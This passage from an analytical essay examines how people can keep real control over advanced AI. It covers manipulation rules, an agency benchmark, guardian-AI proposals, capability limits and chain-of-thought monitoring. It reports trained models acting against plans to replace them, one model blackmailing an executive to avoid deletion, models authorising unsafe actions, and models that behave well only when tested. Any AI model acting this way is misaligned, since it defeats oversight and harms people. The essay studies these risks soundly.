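AI companies have written rules against some of these harms. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and forbids influencing them by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their reason. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

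Under the constitution, Claude should consider whether people would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can just provide it. But if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, Claude should take that into account.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid an assistant from steering users towards its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts. They also forbid flattery. A passage added in October 2025 tells the assistant to support people's relationships with others and not to encourage emotional reliance on itself.

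These rules deal with persuasion better than they deal with loss of skill. A junior programmer may never mention wanting to learn, because she is trying to finish by Friday. Claude could write her code every week for two years without breaking a rule, and by then she might not be able to check it.

Training can also fail to reinforce the rules. Developers commonly reward the system they are training using a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, and had a preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. Although the preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using it to train Claude would probably do little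 to teach Claude to leave people's decisions to them.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models from five developers. The test doesn't measure compliance with any company's rules, and the models are older than Anthropic's 2026 constitution, but it covers much of the same ground. An AI wrote 500 short requests for each of six kinds of behaviour, and another AI marked the models' answers out of ten, taking off points for specified faults. These are the average scores as percentages:

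| Behaviour | What the model has to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Help a user act on an unusual value without steering them towards conventional benefits | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement that the user hasn't asked about | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to a user who asks the model to make it | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guide a student without giving the answer | 34% |
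| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24% |

Anthropic's models averaged 60 per cent on important decisions, compared with 26 for OpenAI's and 18 for xAI's. Models typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models did best overall but came last at avoiding value manipulation, with 25 per cent.

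Newer models weren't consistently better. They asked more clarifying questions, but the scores of Anthropic's models on social boundaries fell from around 90 per cent to between 12 and 24 per cent within about a year. Given the earlier scores, the later models can't have failed for lack of ability. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that developers may have incentives not to build models that refuse close relationships.

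A low score doesn't always mean the model behaved badly. In the value tests, a user might care most about palindromes and want to choose a job on that basis. A model loses points for steering her towards the better-paid job, although a good friend might mention the money. In the decision tests, the user has explicitly asked the model to decide, so a model that refuses is overriding her choice to delegate in order to protect her control over the decision. Human raters also disagreed considerably about the answers, although the AI marker agreed with their average more than they usually agreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. The test also uses single requests, so it can't detect reliance that builds up over months.

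### How far this evidence reaches

The persuasion experiments are probably the most informative about superintelligence, because they indicate how persuasive it would be at the least. If present systems can already out-argue champion debaters in writing, it would be unwise to count on people resisting a much more capable one. The experiments don't show how much more persuasive a superintelligence could be. The AI had no advantage when held to human speed and length, so slowing it down would have been an effective safeguard. But that might do nothing against a superintelligence, which might be able to work out the single sentence that would move a particular person, and nobody can test this on systems that lack the ability.

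Experiments on skill are less informative about whether choices stay one's own. They measure whether people work as well without AI as they used to, which matters when the AI breaks down or somebody has to check it. But a doctor who kept all her skill might still be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning, just as a good school mathematics teacher usually can't check a research proof. So people might have no real authority over such a system's advice even if a large trial found no loss of skill.

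Written rules have a similar limit. Today a person can read one of Claude's answers and tell whether it flatters the user. If a superintelligence influenced people in ways nobody could recognise, a rule against manipulation would work only if the system followed it without being checked. An AI grader like the one in HumanAgencyBench might catch more than people could, if they had some reason to trust it.

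### An adviser that it would be foolish to ignore

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for designing AI that would keep people's authority real. The paper uses "solipsistic" to describe AI whose developers treat the world as fixed, even though people and institutions change in response to the AI. For example, AI changes what people learn, so the abilities users bring to the next AI depend partly on what the last one did for them.

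They illustrate this with an imagined future in which AI is standard in radiology. Junior doctors learn from scans the AI has already marked, and senior doctors lose practice, so both come to miss what the AI misses. The doctors confirm the AI's findings and the AI learns from their confirmations, so agreement between them is no longer evidence that they are right. A hospital that measured only their joint performance might not notice the problem.

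Trivedi and colleagues' rule is to build tools that widen people's options instead of replacing their decisions. They say a system should present the options and defer to human judgement, and people should keep the skill, information and attention they need to exercise meaningful authority rather than a merely formal power to intervene. They also want developers to assess a system's effects on people's skills and choices as part of its ordinary testing.

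This is sensible for an adviser whose mistakes people can catch, but harder to apply to one that is nearly always right. Suppose an adviser diagnoses a disease correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, a good doctor does so 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 patients, they would disagree in about 1,008 cases. The doctor would be right in 9 of those and the adviser in 999. If the doctor always overruled the adviser, she would make 1,000 mistakes instead of 10. Overruling it would help only if she could pick out a group of disagreements in which she was right more than half the time.

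The AI adviser could follow the rule perfectly by listing every possible diagnosis, explaining each one and leaving the decision to the doctor. If she knew how accurate its past recommendations had been, she would still rightly choose its recommendation every time. She would have as many options as before, but her authority over the decision would be only formal.

A less extreme version of this problem may already exist. In a randomised trial Sánchez describes, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. On these cases, doctors would have scored higher by deferring to the model. Sánchez also reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had training in AI. Doctors can therefore trust AI too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong, and simply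 telling them to trust it more or less would fix only one of these mistakes.

Trivedi and colleagues' rule still works where the choice depends on what someone cares about. The woman with the tumour might have to choose between an operation that would give her more years and a treatment that would save her singing voice. The adviser may know exactly what each would do, but if it lists both, she still has a real decision to make. Even if it might predict her choice correctly, little would be lost by asking her, and she would remain free to choose differently.

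Doctors could keep their skill at diagnosis without putting patients at risk. Each doctor could record her own diagnosis before seeing the adviser's, and the hospital could then act on the adviser's. This would take time but wouldn't cause any extra mistakes, and after a few thousand patients she would know whether she did better than the adviser on any kinds of case. However, doctors may not try very hard if their diagnoses never affect anyone.

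People could also give up real authority over individual decisions but keep it over the choice of adviser. Few of us can check a pilot's decisions, but we can find out how often an airline's planes crash and fly with another airline. Anthropic's constitution similarly accepts that people may rely on a source they can't check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust would change if it stopped being reliable.

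People can check how reliable an AI adviser is only when they can see the results for themselves. Hospitals eventually find out which patients had a disease, so they could keep an independent record of the adviser's mistakes. Advice about laws or whom to marry leaves no comparable record. Even with a good record, people couldn't tell an honest adviser from one that gives honest advice until something important is at stake. A hospital could partly guard against this by consulting a second system from a different developer and investigating every case in which the two disagreed. But if both systems had learned from much the same data, they might make the same mistakes, and this check would miss them.

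## AI that guards people and otherwise leaves them alone

People can survive most bad decisions. A man who takes bad advice about his pension suffers for it, but he and his neighbours can learn from the mistake. Some proposals would therefore let people make their own decisions, even bad ones, and use superintelligence only to prevent mistakes from which nobody would recover. This guardian AI would have the power to overrule people, but its designers would intend it to use that power only against specified harms.

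### Nannies, gods, fences and mothers

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the best-known proposal of this kind. He thinks the Singularity, a point at which technology advances too fast for anyone to predict what follows, is probably near and could turn out well or very badly. He suggests building an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited system that would keep the planet under control while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* gives the system mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. According to the Alignment Forum, it would also control humanity's robots.

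The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017), and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. In one, a "protector god" with almost unlimited power looks after human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of running their own lives, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. In another, a "gatekeeper" interferes as little as possible except to stop anyone from creating a rival superintelligence, according to Math Scholar's *The future of artificial intelligence*.

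In Tegmark's "libertarian utopia", people and superintelligences live in separate domains, and strictly enforced property rights, rather than a single guardian, keep the machines out of the human domain. These rights protect what each person owns but not a society's control over its future. If machines earned a thousand times as much as people, they could lawfully buy most of the farms, mines and newspapers.

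Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI. His reason was that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said he didn't know how to build in such instincts technically. Rafizadeh, in a column for Arab News, describes the aim as an AI that values people's well-being as a mother values that of her far less capable child. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

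The comparison only partly supports Hinton. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. Mothers also overrule small children many times a day, mostly over things that are far from catastrophic. This is acceptable partly because children grow up, whereas people would probably never catch up with a superintelligence.

These proposals are short, and some of the answers in this table are inferences from them:

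| Design | What it may prevent | What it leaves alone | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | A premature Singularity, and technology that would hinder its work | Much of ordinary life, though it watches everyone | People can prompt it to reinterpret its goals |
| Gatekeeper | A rival superintelligence | Nearly everything else | Nobody, unless its builders provide a way |
| Protector god | Serious unhappiness, where it can act unnoticed | People's feeling of being in charge | Nobody, since people may not know that there is a rule |
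| Libertarian utopia | Violations of property rights | Whatever owners do with their property | Whoever enforces the rights |
| Maternal AI | Unspecified, but presumably whatever a loving parent would stop | Unspecified | Its developers, at least until they release it |

### One careless laboratory

The main argument for a guardian is that some disasters need only one careless actor. Suppose a hundred laboratories can create a deadly virus, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of releasing one by accident. The chance of getting through a year without a release is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The chance of getting through fifty years is less than 1 per cent.

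An effective guardian would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than voluntary restraint would. If ninety of the hundred laboratories agreed to stop, the other ten would still have a 39 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years. A guardian that prevented 99 per cent of accidents at all hundred would reduce the risk to about 5 per cent. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly suggested that surviving some future technologies might require extremely effective policing of everyone. Humanity may not survive if people insist on making every choice themselves.

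The guardian might itself cause a catastrophe. If there were a 10 per cent chance of that, the total risk over fifty years would be about 14 per cent, still far below the 99 per cent risk without a guardian. But if each laboratory's yearly risk were only 1 in 100,000, the risk without a guardian would be about 5 per cent, and building one would roughly double it. The case for a guardian therefore depends on the chance that it causes a catastrophe and on each laboratory's yearly risk, and nobody can estimate either well.

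Goertzel accepts that a Nanny would be risky, but thinks it can probably be built and may be a necessary evil. But GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a fully friendly superintelligence. If they are right, a safe Nanny would come too late to give people much extra time, because anyone able to build one would be nearly able to build the friendly superintelligence.

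### Who decides what counts as a disaster

Whoever lists the disasters that a guardian AI should prevent would be deciding hard questions for everyone. A virus that would kill a billion people clearly belongs on the list. It is much less clear whether the AI should stop people from having fewer children each generation, or from electing a government that will probably abolish elections.

Even a guardian with an agreed list might interfere constantly. Suppose a university chemistry course adds one in ten million to the chance that somebody kills all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 800 lives, so a guardian that minimised expected deaths would close the course. Its designers could tell it to ignore any activity with less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. But if a hundred laboratories each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, the guardian would ignore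 them all despite their combined risk. If the designers applied the limit to the total risk instead, the guardian could justify interfering with anything that contributed to it, including the chemistry course.

The guardian may be able to take a middle course, such as requiring better locks on the laboratories while letting the research continue. It would still need a rule for how much inconvenience people should accept for each reduction in risk, and setting that rule is the same kind of choice as picking between triage rules.

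The kinds of control people keep also matter. A superintelligence might make every important decision, secure good results only on the most critical problems, block only catastrophic choices, or merely give advice. The case for having it do no more than block catastrophes is that people learn from mistakes they survive, and that much of what makes a life meaningful is being responsible for how it goes. But if the AI could add to its own list of catastrophes, it might end up making every important decision.

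Control over the list of disasters an AI guardian prevents matters more to people than any particular freedom the list leaves them, because they don't know all their aims in advance and discover some only as knowledge and technology change. If the European empires had drawn up such a list in 1800, it would probably have included colonial independence, and a guardian enforcing it would have prevented most of the world from governing itself.

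If people can revise the list, however, reckless or power-hungry people may revise it too. Many countries deal with a similar problem by requiring large majorities to amend their constitutions. That could work here, but only if the guardian obeyed even amendments it considered dangerous.

### A guardian that never interferes

On Pettit's account, an AI guardian that watched over the world for a century without ever having to act would still dominate everyone, because it could interfere whenever it judged that it should. Innovation Vista's summary of *Life 3.0* lists the protector god among the AIs that coexist with people because they want to, not because they have to. People's freedom would then depend on the AI still wanting to coexist with them.

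Rafizadeh hopes that an intelligence far beyond ours would find cruelty and domination self-defeating. He offers this only as a possibility, and his main evidence is that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be kind. Even if he is right, kindness alone wouldn't answer Pettit's objection.

This objection is strongest against the protector god because it acts in secret. When a government closes a laboratory, the owners can demand reasons and go to court. If a hidden guardian made an experiment fail, the scientists would blame themselves or their equipment. Nobody could find out that the guardian had intervened, so nobody could contest its decision.

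A defender could answer that people without a guardian are also dominated if any of a hundred laboratories could kill them. Replacing that threat with one well-meaning guardian might leave them less dominated overall. This reply is good if nothing else could control the laboratories. But laws and inspections might control them, though less completely, and still let people vote out the officials in charge of the inspectors.

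People may also become careless if they expect to be rescued, which insurers call moral hazard. A town with a perfect flood barrier has less reason to keep houses off low ground, and a country with a guardian AI has less reason to keep its own biosafety inspectors. If the guardian then failed or withdrew, people would be in more danger than if they had never had it. They would also have given up responsibility for their own survival, which some would consider a loss even if the guardian lasted forever.

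If people didn't know an AI was guarding them, they wouldn't be tempted to rely on it, but they would also underestimate the risks they faced. After fifty years without a laboratory accident, they would reasonably conclude that their laboratories were safe and stop funding inspections. A visible guardian could avoid this by reporting every accident it prevented and letting the smaller ones happen.

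### Standing down

People might need a guardian AI only for a while. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill describes a similar ideal in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A guardian AI could keep the peace in the meantime, though neither author relies on one. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* describes one that would delay the Singularity until a set time or until certain conditions were met, giving people time to reflect on their values.

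A temporary guardian would answer some of the objections. It would be there only until the danger had passed, and people would have a reason to keep up their skills because they would need them again. But the period of reflection wouldn't be neutral. MacAskill accepts that people might have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and someone would have to choose those institutions before the reflection began.

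The guardian would also need something to make it stand down. Its designers could set an end date, which is easy to check. Goertzel suggested a limit of 200 years. Most people who lived under such a guardian would never have agreed to it, and if the date fell during a crisis, a guardian that cared about people would have a good reason to stay.

A guardian AI that had to stay until people settled their aims might stay forever, because people may never agree. If it had to stay only until the world was safe, it would be hard to tell when it could leave, since the world might be safe only because the AI was there. The AI could test this by withdrawing for a month from one country or one kind of research, much as the city council could test itself by preparing a budget without its AI. Such trials would be dangerous for the worst risks, where even one failure would be unacceptable.

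Goertzel's Nanny would hand control to another AI guardian rather than back to people. The Nanny is also supposed to prevent technology that would hinder it, such as an AI capable of replacing it. Its designers would therefore have to write an exception for its successor, and the Nanny would have to apply it correctly after perhaps two centuries in charge.

A vote would be better, because people could then end the arrangement whenever they wanted. But a guardian strong enough to stop any group on Earth could also stop people trying to switch it off. Its designers might avoid this by making it stronger than any small group but weaker than most of humanity together. For example, its computers could shut down every five years unless 100 governments each supplied a secret key. One reckless government couldn't disable it, but a large enough group of governments could by withholding their keys.

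This might work for a system only slightly more capable than people. A superintelligence could steal the keys, build computers that didn't need them, or persuade the governments to renew. The lock would hold only if the guardian chose not to break it, so people would still depend on the guardian's values.

### Good values or obedience

Developers might try to make a guardian trustworthy by training it to be good or by training it to obey. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) compared the two approaches using constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles and developers train a model on the revisions. One set of principles drew on Aristotle's account of virtue and required the AI to judge every instruction and refuse to degrade itself. The other drew on his notorious account of the "natural slave" and left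 people to decide the AI's ultimate aims.

The researchers gave the trained models an email inbox at an imaginary organisation and ran two tests. In one, the model learned of a decision about itself, such as a plan to replace it or to require approval for its actions. The researchers recorded how often it acted against the decision. In the other, managers had overruled an expert's written warning that something was unlawful or unsafe, and asked the model to authorise it. These are the results for models based on Qwen3.5-35B:

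| Training | Acted against a decision about itself | Authorised the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 54.3% | 17.5% |
| Virtuous principles | 51.2% | 8.5% |
| A single sentence telling it to be virtuous | 43.7% | 8.7% |
| Subordinate principles | 29.3% | 63.0% |

In one case, a drug company's chief medical officer had warned that about 3 per cent of patients might have a serious reaction. The subordinate model released the drug 85 per cent of the time, and the virtuous model 48 per cent. The subordinate principles referred to obeying "lawful and reasoned commands", but the model mostly obeyed unlawful ones too.

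Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that training an AI to be subordinate makes it less likely to escape human control but easier for people to misuse. The comparison between virtuous and subordinate principles supports this. Models based on Mistral-Large showed the same pattern. The subordinate models went against decisions about the model in 20.2 per cent of responses, compared with 42.5 per cent for the virtuous models, but authorised harm in 82.9 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent.

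The evidence for the title's claim about virtue is weaker. In this test, neither virtuous model resisted more than the version trained only to be helpful, and the one based on Mistral-Large resisted less. Virtue training did increase resistance in some other tests. When a user pressed the Qwen models over several turns to give up some power, judges rated their resistance at 6.0 out of 10 after virtue training, 4.8 after helpfulness training and 3.9 after subordinate training. In a much smaller model that already had ordinary safety training, agreement with statements expressing, for example, a desire for more power rose from 32 to 53 per cent after further virtue training. With subordinate training instead, it fell to 15 per cent.

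"Acting against a decision" also covers everything from politely asking managers to reconsider, which most people would want a guardian to do, to blackmail. One model trained to be virtuous did threaten to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled its deletion, after its instructions had told it to put business results above ethics. No serious account of virtue recommends blackmail, so this is better evidence that the training failed to produce virtue than that virtuous systems are dangerous. That failure is still a concern for anyone who plans to rely on a guardian's good character.

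The virtuous principles were also an odd choice for a guardian. Del Pinal and colleagues wanted to study what would be good for an AI if it could have well-being, so they made the AI's own flourishing its highest aim and helping people a means to it. A guardian's designers would more likely put people's right to govern themselves first, and these experiments didn't test that. The researchers say a virtuous superintelligence might let people flourish, but whether people did "would not be entirely up to us". They don't claim it would harm anyone.

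A guardian would have to disobey a corrupt minister who ordered it to ignore a rival's weapons laboratory, but stand down if a fair vote retired it. Training it to obey makes it less likely to refuse the minister, and training it to rely on its own judgement may make it less likely to accept the vote. A possible compromise is a conscientious objector, which refuses to do wrong but doesn't resist correction or removal. That suits an assistant better than a guardian, whose job is to overrule people. A guardian could perhaps overrule anyone except the body entitled to change its rules, but it would then have to recognise that body. If a general seized parliament and ordered the guardian to stand down, it would fail people by obeying him, but by refusing it would be deciding for itself which governments to obey.

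## Limiting how far AI exceeds human understanding

A guardian would be so much more capable than people that they would have to trust its judgement about which governments to obey. Another approach is to stop AI from getting that far ahead. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this on 30 November 2026, arguing that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

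### Why alignment might not be enough

OpenAI makes this claim in one sentence and doesn't argue for it. It seems to rest on two premises:

1. People control a system only if they can tell when they would want it to do something else, and can then make it do that.
2. If a system's plans are far enough beyond people's understanding, people can't tell when they would want something else.

If both are true, people lose control of such a system however good its aims are, because alignment affects what the system does but doesn't make people able to judge it.

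An aligned system would explain its recommendations, but when there are too many reasons for a person to take in, it would have to choose which to present. Suppose a superintelligent system recommends rebuilding a country's electricity grid, and 1,000 considerations bear on the plan, 600 for it and 400 against. The energy minister has time to take in ten. The system could probably win her approval with ten true points in favour, or her refusal with ten true points against. An aligned system wouldn't give her a one-sided list. But even if it kept to six points for and four against, it would have to choose among an enormous number of lists, and some lists would make the objections look much more serious than others would. It could choose the list most likely to lead her to the decision she would make if she understood all 1,000 points. But then it has already worked out her decision, much as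 Yudkowsky's system would work out humanity's, and the briefing is a formality, even though the system has told no lies and would obey if she refused.

The second premise gets some support from the fact that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) uses the title phrase for a newly trained model because its abilities are so hard to predict. But developers can still test the model once they have it, and they may be able to judge its plans even if they could not predict its abilities.

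### Governing experts and institutions

People already control many things they don't understand. Few patients can follow a surgeon's reasoning, and no shareholder understands everything a large oil company does. A parliament can dismiss a general without being able to plan a military campaign. In each case people look at results, ask a second expert, reward success and punish fraud. If these methods also work for AI, the second premise is false, because people could tell when to step in without understanding the plan.

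Speed is one problem with the comparison. Suppose a company's board meets once a month. If AI systems did the staff's work fifty times faster, the board would face more than four years' worth of decisions at each meeting. It could order the systems to wait for approval, but it would then lose most of the benefit of their speed.

Oversight gets harder as the number of AI agents grows. A government department with 1,000 staff might employ 20 auditors. At that ratio, a million AI agents would need 20,000 auditors, each keeping up with fifty very fast workers. AI auditors could do the job, but then people would have to trust those auditors. Human experts also check one another. A surgeon who lies about his results can be exposed to the press by colleagues who trained elsewhere and may dislike him. A million copies of one model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake or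 conceal the same thing.

The comparison works best where people can check results. Someone who doesn't know the factors of 8,633 can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 gives that number, so they could safely accept the answer from a machine they didn't understand. A new battery is nearly as easy to check, because engineers can charge it, drop it and set fire to it. A school curriculum redesigned by AI would be as hard to judge as a new law, whose effects may take decades to appear. Tests also cover only what the testers thought of, so a battery could pass all of them and still leak something nobody measures.

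The argument from incomprehension is therefore weak in much of engineering, where results are quick, visible and reversible, but strong in government, where results are slow and people dispute what they mean. This is a reason to limit how far AI's decisions exceed people's ability to check them, which isn't quite the same as limiting AI's intelligence.

### Limits that move

OpenAI's first principle is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. All frontier developers would follow the same standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones.

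OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on monitorability, which is how well people can use a model's reasoning and behaviour to tell what it is doing and why. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often another AI, reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, such as a plan to fake a test result.

OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get even worse, and models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

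A monitor has to be extremely accurate to be useful at scale. Suppose AI agents do a million tasks a day and sabotage ten of them. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of sabotage and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest work would catch nine of the ten, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, which people would have to search through to find the nine. The developer can estimate the catch rate by planting sabotage, but only for the kinds of sabotage it has thought of.

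Even a perfect monitor wouldn't resolve the argument from incomprehension, because the minister could confirm that her system was hiding nothing and still be unable to judge the plan for the grid. Altman seems to accept that monitoring AI and understanding it are separate problems. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026), he writes that monitorability and alignment will be the limits on progress for now, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

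### Measuring the gap with perplexity

To set thresholds, developers need something to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests, and calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that did come next, then

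perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always guessing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability is 1/4, the perplexity is 4, so lower perplexity is better. If the model gives one token 1/2 and the next 1/8, the product is 1/16, the same as for two tokens at 1/4, so the perplexity is again 4.

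OpenAI's published figures are the logarithm of perplexity, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a perplexity of 8 becomes 2.08 and a perplexity of 4 becomes 1.39. OpenAI's own models score much lower, partly because the text they have to predict is the company's internal computer code:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities Pachocki reports |
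|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | about 2 | about 50% | Unknown |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between a model that could chat and one that solved open problems in mathematics. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is a reason to set a limit below 0.68, but it also means nobody can say what a particular limit would prevent.

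Scores on different texts can't be compared, because some texts, such as railway timetables, are easier to predict than others, such as poems. Even on the same text, the score depends on how a model divides words into tokens. Suppose two models each give a short phrase a probability of 1/64. One splits it into two tokens at 1/8 each and scores 8, while the other splits it into three tokens at 1/4 each and scores 4, although they predicted the phrase equally well. Mint's *Explained* therefore says that comparisons need the same data, divided into tokens the same way.

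Microsoft's AI division has made one such comparison. As Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Suleyman announced that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could do this only because it has access to those data and divides text in the same way as OpenAI. Suleyman suggests that other companies measure bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text itself and would give the two models in the example the same score. The companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on. Developers now compete for the lowest score, but a limit would give them a reason to score badly. A company that knew the test was made of code could do so by leaving code out of its training data.

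Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from longer reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning can solve problems it would get wrong if it had to answer immediately, just as most people can work out 17 times 24 with a pencil but not at once in their heads. Perplexity measures only how well a model immediately predicts the next token of an existing text, so it stays the same however long the developer lets the model think.

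This is a serious gap in the measure. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all the progress between them came from reasoning and other later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 just above GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

Pachocki lists this weakness himself, but argues that the surprising abilities come from the initial training, so perplexity should give warning of them. Perplexity also remains usable after models outgrow older tests, and it doesn't depend on how much of the research AI does. He adds that no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the minimum is. Near that minimum, small improvements in the score would correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so equally spaced thresholds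 would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

Perplexity also doesn't measure anything relative to people. Researchers could ask people to guess the next token, but someone might be very bad at that and still understand the model's plans, or be good at it and not understand them.

### No number, no enforcer, no penalty

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Altman describes the proposal as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

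OpenAI has a decent excuse for not specifying a numerical limit, since any number chosen today would be close to a guess. It has less excuse for not saying who would check compliance. A limit can be enforced only if it has a specific value and someone checks whether companies stay within it. OpenAI published its own scores and says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. That is evidence that it will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but not that its rivals will.

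The limit might also rise too easily. Suppose the rule lets AI be at most twice as capable as people, and counts what people can do with AI tools. If a person using the latest AI can always do at least half of what that AI does alone, the limit never constrains it. A workable rule would have to count what people can do, or at least check, without relying on the AI being limited.

A cap on each model's intelligence also doesn't limit how many copies a company runs. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI can be hard to control without surpassing people at everything, if there is enough of it or it is connected to important decisions. A person might understand any one of a million agents and still not know what they were all doing together.

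A limit that worked would delay cures and weaken defences. In September Pachocki wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, for example by protecting infrastructure from rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. The argument matters most if some developers stay outside the agreement, because then only the defenders would be respecting the limit. If dangerous new abilities kept appearing in models within the limit, that would show that it measured the wrong thing.

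### Limiting speed

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the same day as OpenAI's post. OpenAI would limit how far AI gets ahead of human understanding, while the figures in Amodei's essay are mostly about how fast AI advances. Amodei proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing frontier development more generally. He opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

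The speed limit would be a waiting period, whose details Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent each model from building the next without any human intervention or understanding. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It is also waiting at least six more weeks to start training its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei considers this delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

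Häggström finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He calculates that if people will lose the ability to stop AI after six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days each time would delay that point by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the 90-day wait would delay it by about a year and a half. These delays would be shorter if the company kept making progress with its older models during each wait, as it could. Extra time also narrows the gap only if people get better at checking AI as time passes. If they get better only when they have a new model to study, slower releases would delay the problem without making it smaller.

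Amodei's plan goes beyond speed. WPXI reports that he would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to OpenAI's second principle, but he says more about enforcement, proposing mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports these requirements but doubts they would be effective, because he can't see how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

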